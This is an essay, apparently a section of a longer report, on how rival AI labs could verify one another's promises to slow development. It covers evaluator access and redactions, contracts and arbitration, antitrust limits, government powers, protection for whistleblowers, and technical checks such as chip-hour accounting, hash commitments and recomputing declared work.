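Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem that even independent evaluators may be unable to publish the evidence they see. In METR's November assessment, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are but not the missing evidence itself.

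Anthropic's reason is legitimate, because a detailed account of how it had sped up its research could help competitors do the same. But those competitors would also be the other parties to a slowdown agreement. They would have to accept METR's conclusion largely on trust, so it would matter even more who had appointed METR.

Evidence can also be inconclusive when nobody hides it. METR estimated from one set of benchmark scores that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If labs had promised to keep progress below twice the old rate, METR could not have determined whether Anthropic had broken the promise, even after eleven weeks inside the company. An evaluator can more easily determine whether staff used a model before it passed its tests, by comparing two dates.

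Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that inconsistent methods also make evaluations hard to compare. That would be a particular problem for rival companies, which would each want to know whether the others were meeting the same standard.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank supervisors?

Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. This is accurate about where the supervisors work. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at the largest national banks, and they follow the same bank throughout the year.

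Bank examiners have much more authority than METR. Federal law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. It also charges banks compulsory fees, so a bank cannot cut off its supervisor's funding after a bad report. METR can publish criticism and say that Anthropic redacted evidence, but it cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

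Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedding people in companies, but did not say that METR would have a regulator's powers. Gyges calls the comparison a malicious lie, partly because bank regulators "will send bank employees to prison". The accusation seems unfair to Amodei, and the quotation overstates what regulators do, since prosecutors and courts handle crimes. Still, readers could easily find the comparison more reassuring than they should.

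Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

The comparison has another limit for agreements between companies. Bank examination reports are confidential, so each bank relies on the supervisor to apply the same rules to the others. AI companies have no such supervisor, so each would need to learn directly whether the others were complying. Anthropic plans a proposal for 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. This may narrow the gap.

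### Why a rival cannot yet rely on the findings

For an agreement between companies, the main gap is that evaluators report to the host company and the public, under terms that each company settles without its rivals. METR can tell the public that it considers Anthropic's risk low, but it has no duty to tell OpenAI whether Anthropic kept a particular promise. The outside auditors that the White House Accord's signatories must hire by the end of December will not fill this gap, because they report to each company's board.

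Separate access terms for each company also reward secrecy. Anthropic gave METR broad access, and METR then published the uncomfortable finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A lab that shows evaluators less gives them less to criticise, so it may appear safer than a more open lab unless everyone knows how much each evaluator could see.

How much a clean report should raise a rival's confidence depends on how much the evaluator can examine. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI is keeping a promise. An evaluator would catch 80% of breaches in the areas it can examine, but it can examine only half of the areas where one might occur, so it would catch 40% overall. Ignoring false alarms, a clean report would raise Anthropic's confidence to about 71%. If the evaluator could examine everything, a clean report would raise it to about 88%. In the opening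 section's example of a company that feared a careless rival in the lead, slowing down became the better choice only when confidence exceeded 83%.

Redactions can reduce confidence as much as narrow scope does. If OpenAI could keep half of the discovered breaches out of the report, Anthropic would again be only 71% confident, even if the evaluator had full access.

### Terms that rivals could use

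A common scope would be the most useful change. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now proposes to examine three subjects at each developer: alignment, control of internal agents, and how much AI is speeding up research. An agreement would need to add questions about the specific promises, as the table shows.

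| Provision | Closest existing work | What evaluators would also need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of training runs | METR reviewed Anthropic's training compute and will study one large run at OpenAI. | Whether the company gave notice of every run above the threshold |
| Cap on capabilities research | METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. | What each computing job was for |
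| Tests before internal deployment | Apollo will examine how OpenAI's models behave in internal use. | Whether ordinary work began before the model passed |
| Incident reporting | METR will see records from OpenAI's monitoring of one run. | Whether the company told the other parties in time |
| Misuse safeguards | Accenture will test Anthropic's safeguards. | Whether the safeguards meet the agreed standard |

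The auditor's conclusions would be easier to trust if the labs appointed it jointly. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, described in the opening section, every lab hires the same auditor. The labs could go further and sign a single fixed-term contract under which no company could dismiss the auditor on its own. They could also pay equal shares into a common fund, as long as the payments did not depend on the findings. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, so it would need to keep relying on donations or leave the paid work to another organisation.

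Rivals would also need reports they could compare. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. The labs could extend such a standard so that each promise receives one of three findings: the company complied, the company breached it, or the evaluator could not tell. The company could redact supporting evidence, but not the finding. A person chosen by all the parties, rather than the company or its board, could settle disputes over redactions.

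The finding "could not tell" would be useful only if rivals learned the reason quickly. Transluce will publish the requests that OpenAI declined, which is a good start, but a rival that reads about a refusal months later may already have fallen behind. An agreement could require the evaluator to notify the other parties within five days of a refusal, naming the promise and the type of record but not revealing the secret. If the company still refused after, say, 30 days, the others could treat that as a breach. These notices should not wait while the company uses its time to fix a problem before publication, because the company could then end a breach before its rivals heard of it.

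These changes could make companies less candid. A researcher may be happy to show Goodfire a failed experiment if the purpose is to improve the model, but not if a competitor could receive the result as an accusation against the lab. Labs could reduce this problem by using different staff as advisers and compliance evaluators, with no automatic sharing of information between them.

Finding enough evaluators may be just as hard. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges. Placing six people at each of the accord's six signatories would take 36.

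## Sovereign consent: what companies lack and what they have instead

The terms suggested above for evaluators assume that one AI company can give another an enforceable right to check it. Someone who knows arms control might object as follows:

1. Inspectors get their right to enter a site from treaties.
2. Only states can make treaties.
3. Therefore, AI companies cannot inspect one another.

The second premise is mostly true. A company cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, although international organisations such as the IAEA also sign agreements with governments. The first premise is false, because a treaty is only one way of recording consent. American inspectors could watch the gate at Votkinsk because the Soviet Union had agreed to it, and New START inspections ended when Russia stopped agreeing. Companies also consent to inspection, by contract. Publishing contracts often let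 an author's accountant examine the publisher's sales records, and software licences often let the seller audit a customer's computers.

### What a contract can provide

A contract is stronger than a treaty in one respect. A court can order a company to open its records or pay for refusing, whereas no court could make Russia readmit American inspectors in 2022.

The labs' public pledges do not give their rivals this power. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes a right of evaluators to publish what access they did not get. If Anthropic stopped its evaluators from doing so, OpenAI would have no obvious claim against it.

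Suppose instead that the two companies sign a contract to finish agreed tests before any internal deployment. An audit clause names a joint auditor and lists the records the auditor can demand. Each company also puts money in escrow with a neutral party, who holds it and pays it out if a stated event occurs. The auditor then asks OpenAI for its access logs, and OpenAI refuses.

Anthropic could take the refusal to arbitration, where a private judge decides the dispute under rules both sides accepted in advance. The International Chamber of Commerce normally appoints an emergency arbitrator within two days, who should decide within 15 days. If a full tribunal later finds a breach, the escrow agent pays Anthropic. If OpenAI still withholds the logs, Anthropic can ask a court to enforce the tribunal's award.

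Arbitration would also make the agreement easier to enforce against foreign signatories. The 1958 New York Convention obliges courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. Chinese courts could therefore enforce an award against a Chinese lab that signed, at least on paper.

Damages are harder to arrange. American courts enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty meant to deter a breach. Nobody can calculate exactly what a lab loses when a rival starts using a model six weeks early, which helps to justify a fixed sum. But a sum that courts would enforce might still be too small to deter cheating.

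Courts also refuse to enforce illegal agreements. If a promise to slow down breaks competition law, the audit clause attached to it will probably be unenforceable too.

### What contracts cannot replace

Treaty inspectors usually have legal immunity. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host country cannot arrest them or seize their papers. A private auditor has no such protection. The labs can promise not to sue the auditor and pay for its insurance, but they cannot stop a court from demanding its notes in an unrelated lawsuit.

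States can also put pressure on a violator in ways unrelated to weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the IAEA cannot punish anyone itself but can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Companies that tried something similar, such as jointly refusing to do business with a lab that had cheated, could be breaking the law. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress designers who boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. The guild had sent shoppers to check the stores, audited its members' books and set up its own tribunals.

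A company can leave a contract more easily than most governments can leave a treaty. It can wait for the contract to expire, break it and pay for the breach, move the forbidden work to a subsidiary, or merge with another firm. An American company in bankruptcy can also ask the court for permission to abandon contracts it has not finished performing. Lawyers can close some of these routes by binding affiliates and successors and by holding the escrow money for years. Governments can withdraw from treaties too, but withdrawing harms their relations with other governments, while a lab might mainly lose a sum that its investors would gladly pay to beat its competitors.

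The largest gap is that a contract binds only those who sign it, so Oracle and every other cloud host would have to consent separately. Nothing obliges a new company or a foreign rival to join. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, but each state can make laws for everyone in its territory.

### How the chemical treaty reaches private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on states' power to bind companies. No chemical company signed the convention, but each member state must pass laws that apply it to private firms. The United States did so with the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

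Even under this act, an inspection starts with a request for consent:

1. The government notifies the plant's owner or operator and asks permission. The owner can refuse for any reason or for none.
2. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge. It has to explain how the plant came to be chosen, but it does not need evidence of wrongdoing.
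3. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.
4. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection can face a civil penalty, originally up to $25,000 per violation. A knowing violation can also bring up to a year in prison.

The warrant rules exist because the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a treaty does not remove that protection. The probable cause requirement could be a serious obstacle, since a foreign government's suspicion might not convince an American judge. The act also lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives an accused government no right to refuse.

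Congress also protected business secrets. Confidential business information that the government collects under the act is exempt from public-records requests, and officials who wilfully disclose it without authority commit a crime. International inspectors have immunity, so a company might have nobody to sue if they leaked its trade secrets. The act therefore lets the company seek compensation from the US government.

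AI companies could copy that last arrangement by setting up a common fund to compensate companies for leaks by the auditor, but they could not copy the warrant. A similar law for AI would cover Oracle and a start-up founded next year, whether or not they supported the agreement.

Concern for trade secrets can also stop a government from accepting verification at all. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system, and the United States rejected a proposal to add one because it was worried about proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues.

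### Nuclear operators that review one another

American electricity companies built a system of mutual checks without a treaty. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another accident at any plant could end the whole nuclear power industry.

About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff on loan from other operators spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching the work and interviewing employees. INPO then rates the plant. It does not publish the results, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a plant with a poor rating pays more for insurance.

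Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president sent the plant's owner a scathing letter in January 1988, and the owner's top executives soon left. Reviews can also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

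INPO is the best evidence that companies will let one another's staff examine their failures, but it is weaker evidence that fierce competitors would. In 1979, electricity companies mostly served separate regions and competed little for customers. They would also have shared the cost of a disaster, because federal law requires every reactor operator to contribute if damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance. AI labs compete for the same customers and have no shared insurance.

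The history of Peach Bottom partly supports Karpf (2026), who argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that embedded monitoring does not work without government oversight and the threat of heavy fines. He compares Anthropic's plan to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also expects evaluators on ordinary salaries to eventually apply for jobs at the lab they assess. INPO has the same problem in principle, since its reviewers come from the industry, but the regulator can close a plant regardless of INPO's assessment.

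Labs could imitate the insurance by setting up a mutual insurer that charges more to companies that fail or refuse audits. The higher premiums would penalise a breach automatically, and the insurer would have its own reason to want accurate findings.

### AC-Treuhand and the problem of checking rivals

The second precedent for checking among rivals is a warning. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, worked for producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives used in plastics. The producers were fixing prices and dividing up customers. AC-Treuhand organised their meetings, collected their sales figures and shared them among the producers, and helped settle their disputes.

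In 2009 the European Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a consultancy, €348,000 for its role in a cartel of stabiliser makers. The firm argued that it neither made nor sold stabilisers, so it could not have restricted competition in that market. The EU Court of Justice rejected this defence on 22 October 2015. It held that a consultancy can be liable if it intends to contribute to a cartel's aims and either knows what the members are doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk.

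In an earlier cartel, for chemicals called organic peroxides, AC-Treuhand calculated how far each producer had departed from its agreed market share. It kept the secret market-share papers in a safe in Zurich. An auditor who calculates how far each lab has exceeded a compute cap would do much the same job.

Like labs, members of a cartel face the prisoner's dilemma described in the opening section. Each gains by secretly undercutting the others, so they all need a way to catch cheats. Good verification makes agreements more effective, which increases the harm done by unlawful ones. The legality of an audit therefore depends mainly on what the parties have agreed to do.

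### Which exchanges look like cartel monitoring

Competition authorities worry most when rivals privately exchange recent figures or future plans about prices, output or new products, especially if the figures identify individual companies and the market has few companies. Until they withdrew their guidance in 2023, American agencies accepted some exchanges as safe if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and the figures combined data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. Those conditions still show why verification is awkward, because six labs could supply enough data for an average, but nobody could tell from it which lab had cheated.

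Information about safety failures is much less sensitive. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

The table applies these principles to the five sample provisions.

| Provision | What could look like cartel monitoring | A safer way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Very little, unless a report includes customer details or product plans | Send rivals the technical facts only |
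| Misuse safeguards | Little, if the standard covers only dangerous uses | Share test results for released models |
| Tests before internal deployment | Dates that reveal when a new product is coming | The auditor confirms that the tests came first and withholds the dates until release |
| Notice of training runs | The size and timing of a rival's next model | Send details to the auditor, and tell rivals only that a run above the threshold is about to start |
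| Cap on capabilities research | The cap itself, because it limits competition in research | The auditor reports only whether each company is under the cap, after the parties get legal clearance for the cap |

Earlier sections suggested giving rivals a register of internal models with dates and the size range of each training run. The labs should probably let the auditor hold those details for a few months before rivals see them. Rivals would then be less able to check the auditor's work, so they would have more reason to insist on choosing the auditor jointly.

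VCAD's public compute accounts are easier to defend than a private exchange because customers and regulators can read them too. Publication does not remove the risk entirely, since cartels can use public figures to catch members who cheat. A law requiring the accounts would help, because each lab would then be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

### What an independent intermediary changes

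An intermediary can keep one lab's raw data from the others, so that no lab uses a compliance check to plan a product launch or set a price. It can also reduce a thousand pages of logs to a single finding. For the first four provisions, using an intermediary may remove most of the antitrust risk.

An auditor cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful, and after AC-Treuhand it may share the liability. DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) emphasises that awareness is key to this kind of liability. An auditor whose contract tells it to enforce a cap could hardly claim to be unaware of the cap.

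The cap is the hardest case because it restrains research, and regulators have treated such restraints as serious offences. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned diesel exhaust. AI labs would say that, unlike the carmakers, they were holding back a dangerous technology rather than one that protected the public. That moral difference is real, but American courts may not be able to give it much weight. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

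EU law may allow some agreements between AI companies. Article 101 prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", but exempts those that meet four conditions: they must bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions, and not eliminate competition. A testing standard could plausibly meet all four. A cap would be hard to justify as indispensable if the Commission thought that testing alone would make the models safe enough. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines how cooperation on AI might fit these rules and suggests ways to reduce conflict with them.

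### What the authorities said in 2026

Amodei thinks some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support, while Altman thinks OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. These views are compatible because the legal risk depends on the kind of coordination. A lab can admit evaluators on its own authority and can probably exchange incident reports with its rivals, but a joint limit on research is much riskier.

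American officials were skeptical of the request for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His personal opinion was that the combination could protect established companies from new competitors. The Trump administration made a similar complaint, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A senior US official was more open to narrower cooperation and said that enforcers needed to hear more before deciding whether it was a problem (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

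Earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's own request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Some antitrust specialists think existing law leaves companies enough room to coordinate on AI safety. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal routes, with differing degrees of protection and oversight. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages against registered research ventures and standards bodies.

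Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published the answers anonymously, so they can't be generalized to the profession. One respondent warned of a history of anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies should balance safety against competition.

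Several respondents recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. Labs could request one now for the testing and incident provisions. But a letter would not stop private lawsuits, and successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. The labs already face such a suit. On 21 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a claim that the four companies had unlawfully coordinated to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers. None of them had signed a slowdown agreement at the time. A contract with audit clauses would remove any doubt that an agreement existed, and the main question would then be whether it was lawful.

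The European Commission's antitrust chief said competition between AI companies reduces risk, which suggests little sympathy for a joint slowdown. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more encouraging, saying the EU would bring the labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development (Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*).

Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that Amodei can seek a waiver in Washington but that "Europe has nobody to ask". Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions of Article 101, though the Commission can give the labs informal guidance on new questions.

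### Governments as inspectors

A government can demand evidence from an AI developer that a rival company cannot. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It can require documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

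These powers do not depend on an agreement between the labs, and they cover any company that sells in Europe, including new entrants and Chinese developers. The EU has told AI companies to prove they comply with its safety rules if they want to operate there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. The White House Accord, by contrast, leaves American companies to police themselves (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued for combining industry-developed standards with government oversight (Borak, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, 2026).

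The Commission would still be an imperfect inspector for the sample provisions. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so it is unclear how far the Commission could examine a model that a lab uses only internally, the subject of the testing provision. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so it might know that OpenAI had broken a promise without telling Anthropic. The labs could partly solve this by agreeing to tell the joint auditor about any formal finding against them.

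In the United States, the FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. It plans to question executives at leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, about possible dangers to consumers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The investigation was advancing by October, but Gold (2026), in *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*, reported doubts about how deep it would go under an administration that prefers light regulation. In a consumer investigation, the FTC might uncover a false public claim about safeguards, but it would have less reason to ask how much compute a lab uses for research.

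OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* would leave decisions about the pace of AI to democratic processes rather than to any one company. If a government set the limits by law, the labs would no longer need to agree on them, and much of the antitrust problem would disappear.

### Employees who report a breach

Informants rather than inspectors exposed some of the best-known treaty violations. Wasil and colleagues recount how defectors disclosed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme and how an opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. An AI company's engineers are in a similar position because they would know if colleagues were using an untested model, even if the company had kept the use out of its logs.

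They also risk their jobs by saying so. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had earlier sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's defences against foreign spies, and that the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. By his account, the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who was right, but other employees may have concluded that raising concerns was risky.

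The law has improved since then, mainly for reports to governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to certain authorities or managers. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. *Radical Optionality* recommends that employees of frontier companies generally be able to report risks to appropriate government offices without retaliation.

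None of this clearly protects an engineer who tells another company that their employer has broken a promise. Federal trade-secret law protects people who confidentially tell an official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of the law, but breaking a private contract does not usually count as one. An engineer who told a rival directly could be fired and sued.

The labs could use their agreement to fill this gap. Each could release its staff from confidentiality duties when they speak to the joint auditor, and give them the right to enforce that promise themselves. The agreement could also require a company that dismissed someone within a year of a report to show an arbitrator that it had another reason. The auditor would still need logs or a second witness before reporting a breach, because employees can be mistaken and a rival might encourage a false accusation.

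## Countable objects: why model weights are harder to verify than missiles

Even if rival AI labs settled the legal questions and hired a joint auditor, the auditor would still need something to count. Arms inspectors usually had physical objects to inspect. They could count missiles because each one was large and took a factory months to build. They could find a missile at a declared base or on its way to one, and its identifier stayed with it from the factory onwards. They could also confirm that a weapon had been permanently destroyed. To comply with START I, for example, the US Air Force cut up B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to photograph.

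Model weights have none of these properties.

### Copying, moving, changing and deleting a model

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a drive the size of a shirt pocket, and a data-centre link running at 400 gigabits a second can transmit it in 20 seconds. The copy works as well as the original. Companies also routinely make many copies, because each group of chips that serves customers needs its own. A limit on the number of copies would therefore be hard to check and wouldn't mean much.

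Weights are also harder to locate than missiles. Satellites could look for a missile once Russia had announced that it was leaving the Votkinsk missile plant. A lab could send weights to a rented data centre on another continent in minutes, over cables that already carry its customers' traffic.

A permanent tag would also fail because weights change whenever training continues, whereas a missile in a silo stays the same. A few hours of further training can add a skill or remove a safeguard, and the result is a new file. This is a particular problem for the provision on misuse safeguards, because once a company publishes its weights, users can train the safeguards away and the company cannot recall the file.

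Deletion is the hardest property to prove. Engineers can show that one particular machine no longer holds a model. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test of the method, which has three steps:

1. The verifier sends the machine a starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough data to fill its whole memory.
2. The verifier asks for the data at randomly chosen locations.
3. The machine has to answer within about a thousandth of a second, which is too short to recalculate the data. It can answer reliably only if it stored the data, and then it has no room left for weights.

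Amodo Design ran a basic version of the wipe on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of memory, plus an attached drive. After further tests on a server with H200 chips, the company estimated that wiping one tray of a modern GB200 server would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. The operator has to wipe everything at once, because it could otherwise move the model from one disk to another ahead of the wipe. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

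Completely wiping a data centre would not reveal a copy of the weights on a drive in someone's desk. Model weights may be more like bacteria than missiles, because a laboratory can regrow a destroyed stock of bacteria from one hidden vial.

### Silos, fermenters, chips and weights

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain more generally why some technologies are hard to control. They compare technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in both civilian industry and military work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses their work to contrast missile silos with the fermenters used in biotechnology, and places AI computing between the two. The table adds model weights.

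| Object | Distinguishability | Integration with civilian industry |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | High. It is large, fixed and has one purpose. | Low |
| Fermenter | Low. It can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. | High. Breweries and drug companies depend on it. |
| AI chips | Mixed. A large data centre is easy to recognise, but its work is not. | High. One cluster can serve customers, researchers and the military. |
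| Model weights | Low. The same file can answer customers' questions and design the next model. | Very high. The file is the company's main product. |

Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look exposes more legitimate business when integration is high. Fermenters and model weights have both problems. Daley cautions that physical structure was only one obstacle to inspecting biological weapons, since negotiators also disagreed about commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

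For companies, the relevant line is between permitted and forbidden work rather than civilian and military work. The two are even more closely integrated, because the same engineers may do both on the same chips in one afternoon. But weights are easier to assess than a fermenter in one respect, because an evaluator with access to a model can run it and measure what it can do, whereas an inspector learns little about future production from an empty tank. It is harder to confirm that the evaluator has the right model and that no others exist.

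### Counting chips instead

The usual reply is that verifiers can monitor chips instead of counting weights, because a hidden copy does nothing until someone runs it or trains it further, and both require chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because they are physical. The IAEA similarly concentrated on nuclear material, which every bomb needs, rather than on bomb designs.

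The agency's accounts start with a physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a site. Inspectors then work out a material balance:

**Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 30 kg and ships 25 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The difference may be due to theft, measurement error or material stuck in the pipes.

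In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes a hardware inventory report as the AI version of the listing. It would cover a data centre's chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no central authority can demand such reports. Labs could avoid that obstacle by agreeing by contract to give the reports to a joint auditor.

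An auditor would need two balances. The first is for chips and works just like the one for plutonium. The auditor takes the number of chips at the start of the month, adds deliveries, and subtracts the chips sold or scrapped and those left at the end. The auditor could compare the deliveries with the supplier's sales records. Nvidia signed the White House Accord, so it might be willing to help.

The second balance is for the work that the chips do:

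**Unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − logged work − confirmed idle time**

Take a company with 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, they provide 72 million chip-hours. If the logs and confirmed idle time account for 95% of this, 3.6 million chip-hours are unexplained. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves at 40% of its peak, the gap is:

3,600,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

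That is about half of what the largest training runs used in 2024, by Wasil and colleagues' estimate. Frontier runs have grown since. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a month's gap would cover only 1% of that run. The company would have to hide a gap of this size for about 16 years to reach the sample notice threshold of 10^27 FLOP.

The gap is more serious than it looks for two reasons. First, some companies have more and faster chips. As calculated earlier, 6% of a site like Stargate Abilene could reach the threshold in about eight months. Second, instead of one large run, a company could use the gap to conduct 5,000 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each in a month, which would matter a great deal under a cap on capabilities research.

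Unused plutonium stays in the store, where inspectors can weigh it again, but an unused chip-hour can't be measured after it has passed. An auditor of computing use therefore depends on records made at the time, and a company could easily log hidden work as idle time or repairs.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and other uses, would reveal too little about covert development. A company could report every chip-hour and still use an untested model for research. VCAD, the audited compute account described earlier, adds a description of each job. The company writes these descriptions, and the methods below are ways to check them.

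### How a hash commits a company to one model

A hash, the short code that can show whether two files match, could also commit a company in advance to the model that it submits for testing:

1. Before the tests, the company calculates the hash of its weights file. With SHA-256, a standard function, the result is 64 characters long.
2. It sends the code to the auditor, who records the date. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the code.
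3. When the tests start, the auditor watches the company calculate the hash of the file under test and checks that the two codes match.
4. Months later, the auditor picks a server that staff use for ordinary work and asks for the hash of the weights on it.

If the company changes even one number in the file, the file's SHA-256 code, or hash, will change. No known method can produce a second file with the same hash, so the company cannot swap in another model and claim that it passed. Software companies have used hashes for decades to show that a download is genuine.

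Identifying models by their hashes is almost too strict, because a harmless correction changes the hash as thoroughly as a month of new training does. A lab that updates its model every week would seem to have a new model every week. The agreement would have to define which changes require new tests. For example, each new entry in the register could list the previous version and the compute spent on the change, and the agreement could require full tests above a set amount of compute.

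A hash also gives no information about files the company did not submit, and it doesn't prove that a server is using the file with the matching hash. A dishonest company could keep the approved weights on disk and run something else.

### Checking a declared job by doing it again

Recomputation addresses that last problem. The auditor repeats a small sample of the company's declared work and compares the results:

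1. For each job, the company stores the input, the output, the hash of the model, the software version and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
2. It promptly sends the auditor hashes of these records, so that it cannot rewrite them later.
3. The auditor chooses some of the jobs at random.
4. An isolated computer repeats them with the committed weights.
5. If an output does not match the record, the auditor investigates.

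*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes much the same procedure for a company's internal security, to catch someone smuggling out weights hidden in a model's answers.

The sample can be small. If 1% of the declared jobs are false, 300 random checks will include at least one false job about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300), whether the company ran a million jobs or a billion.

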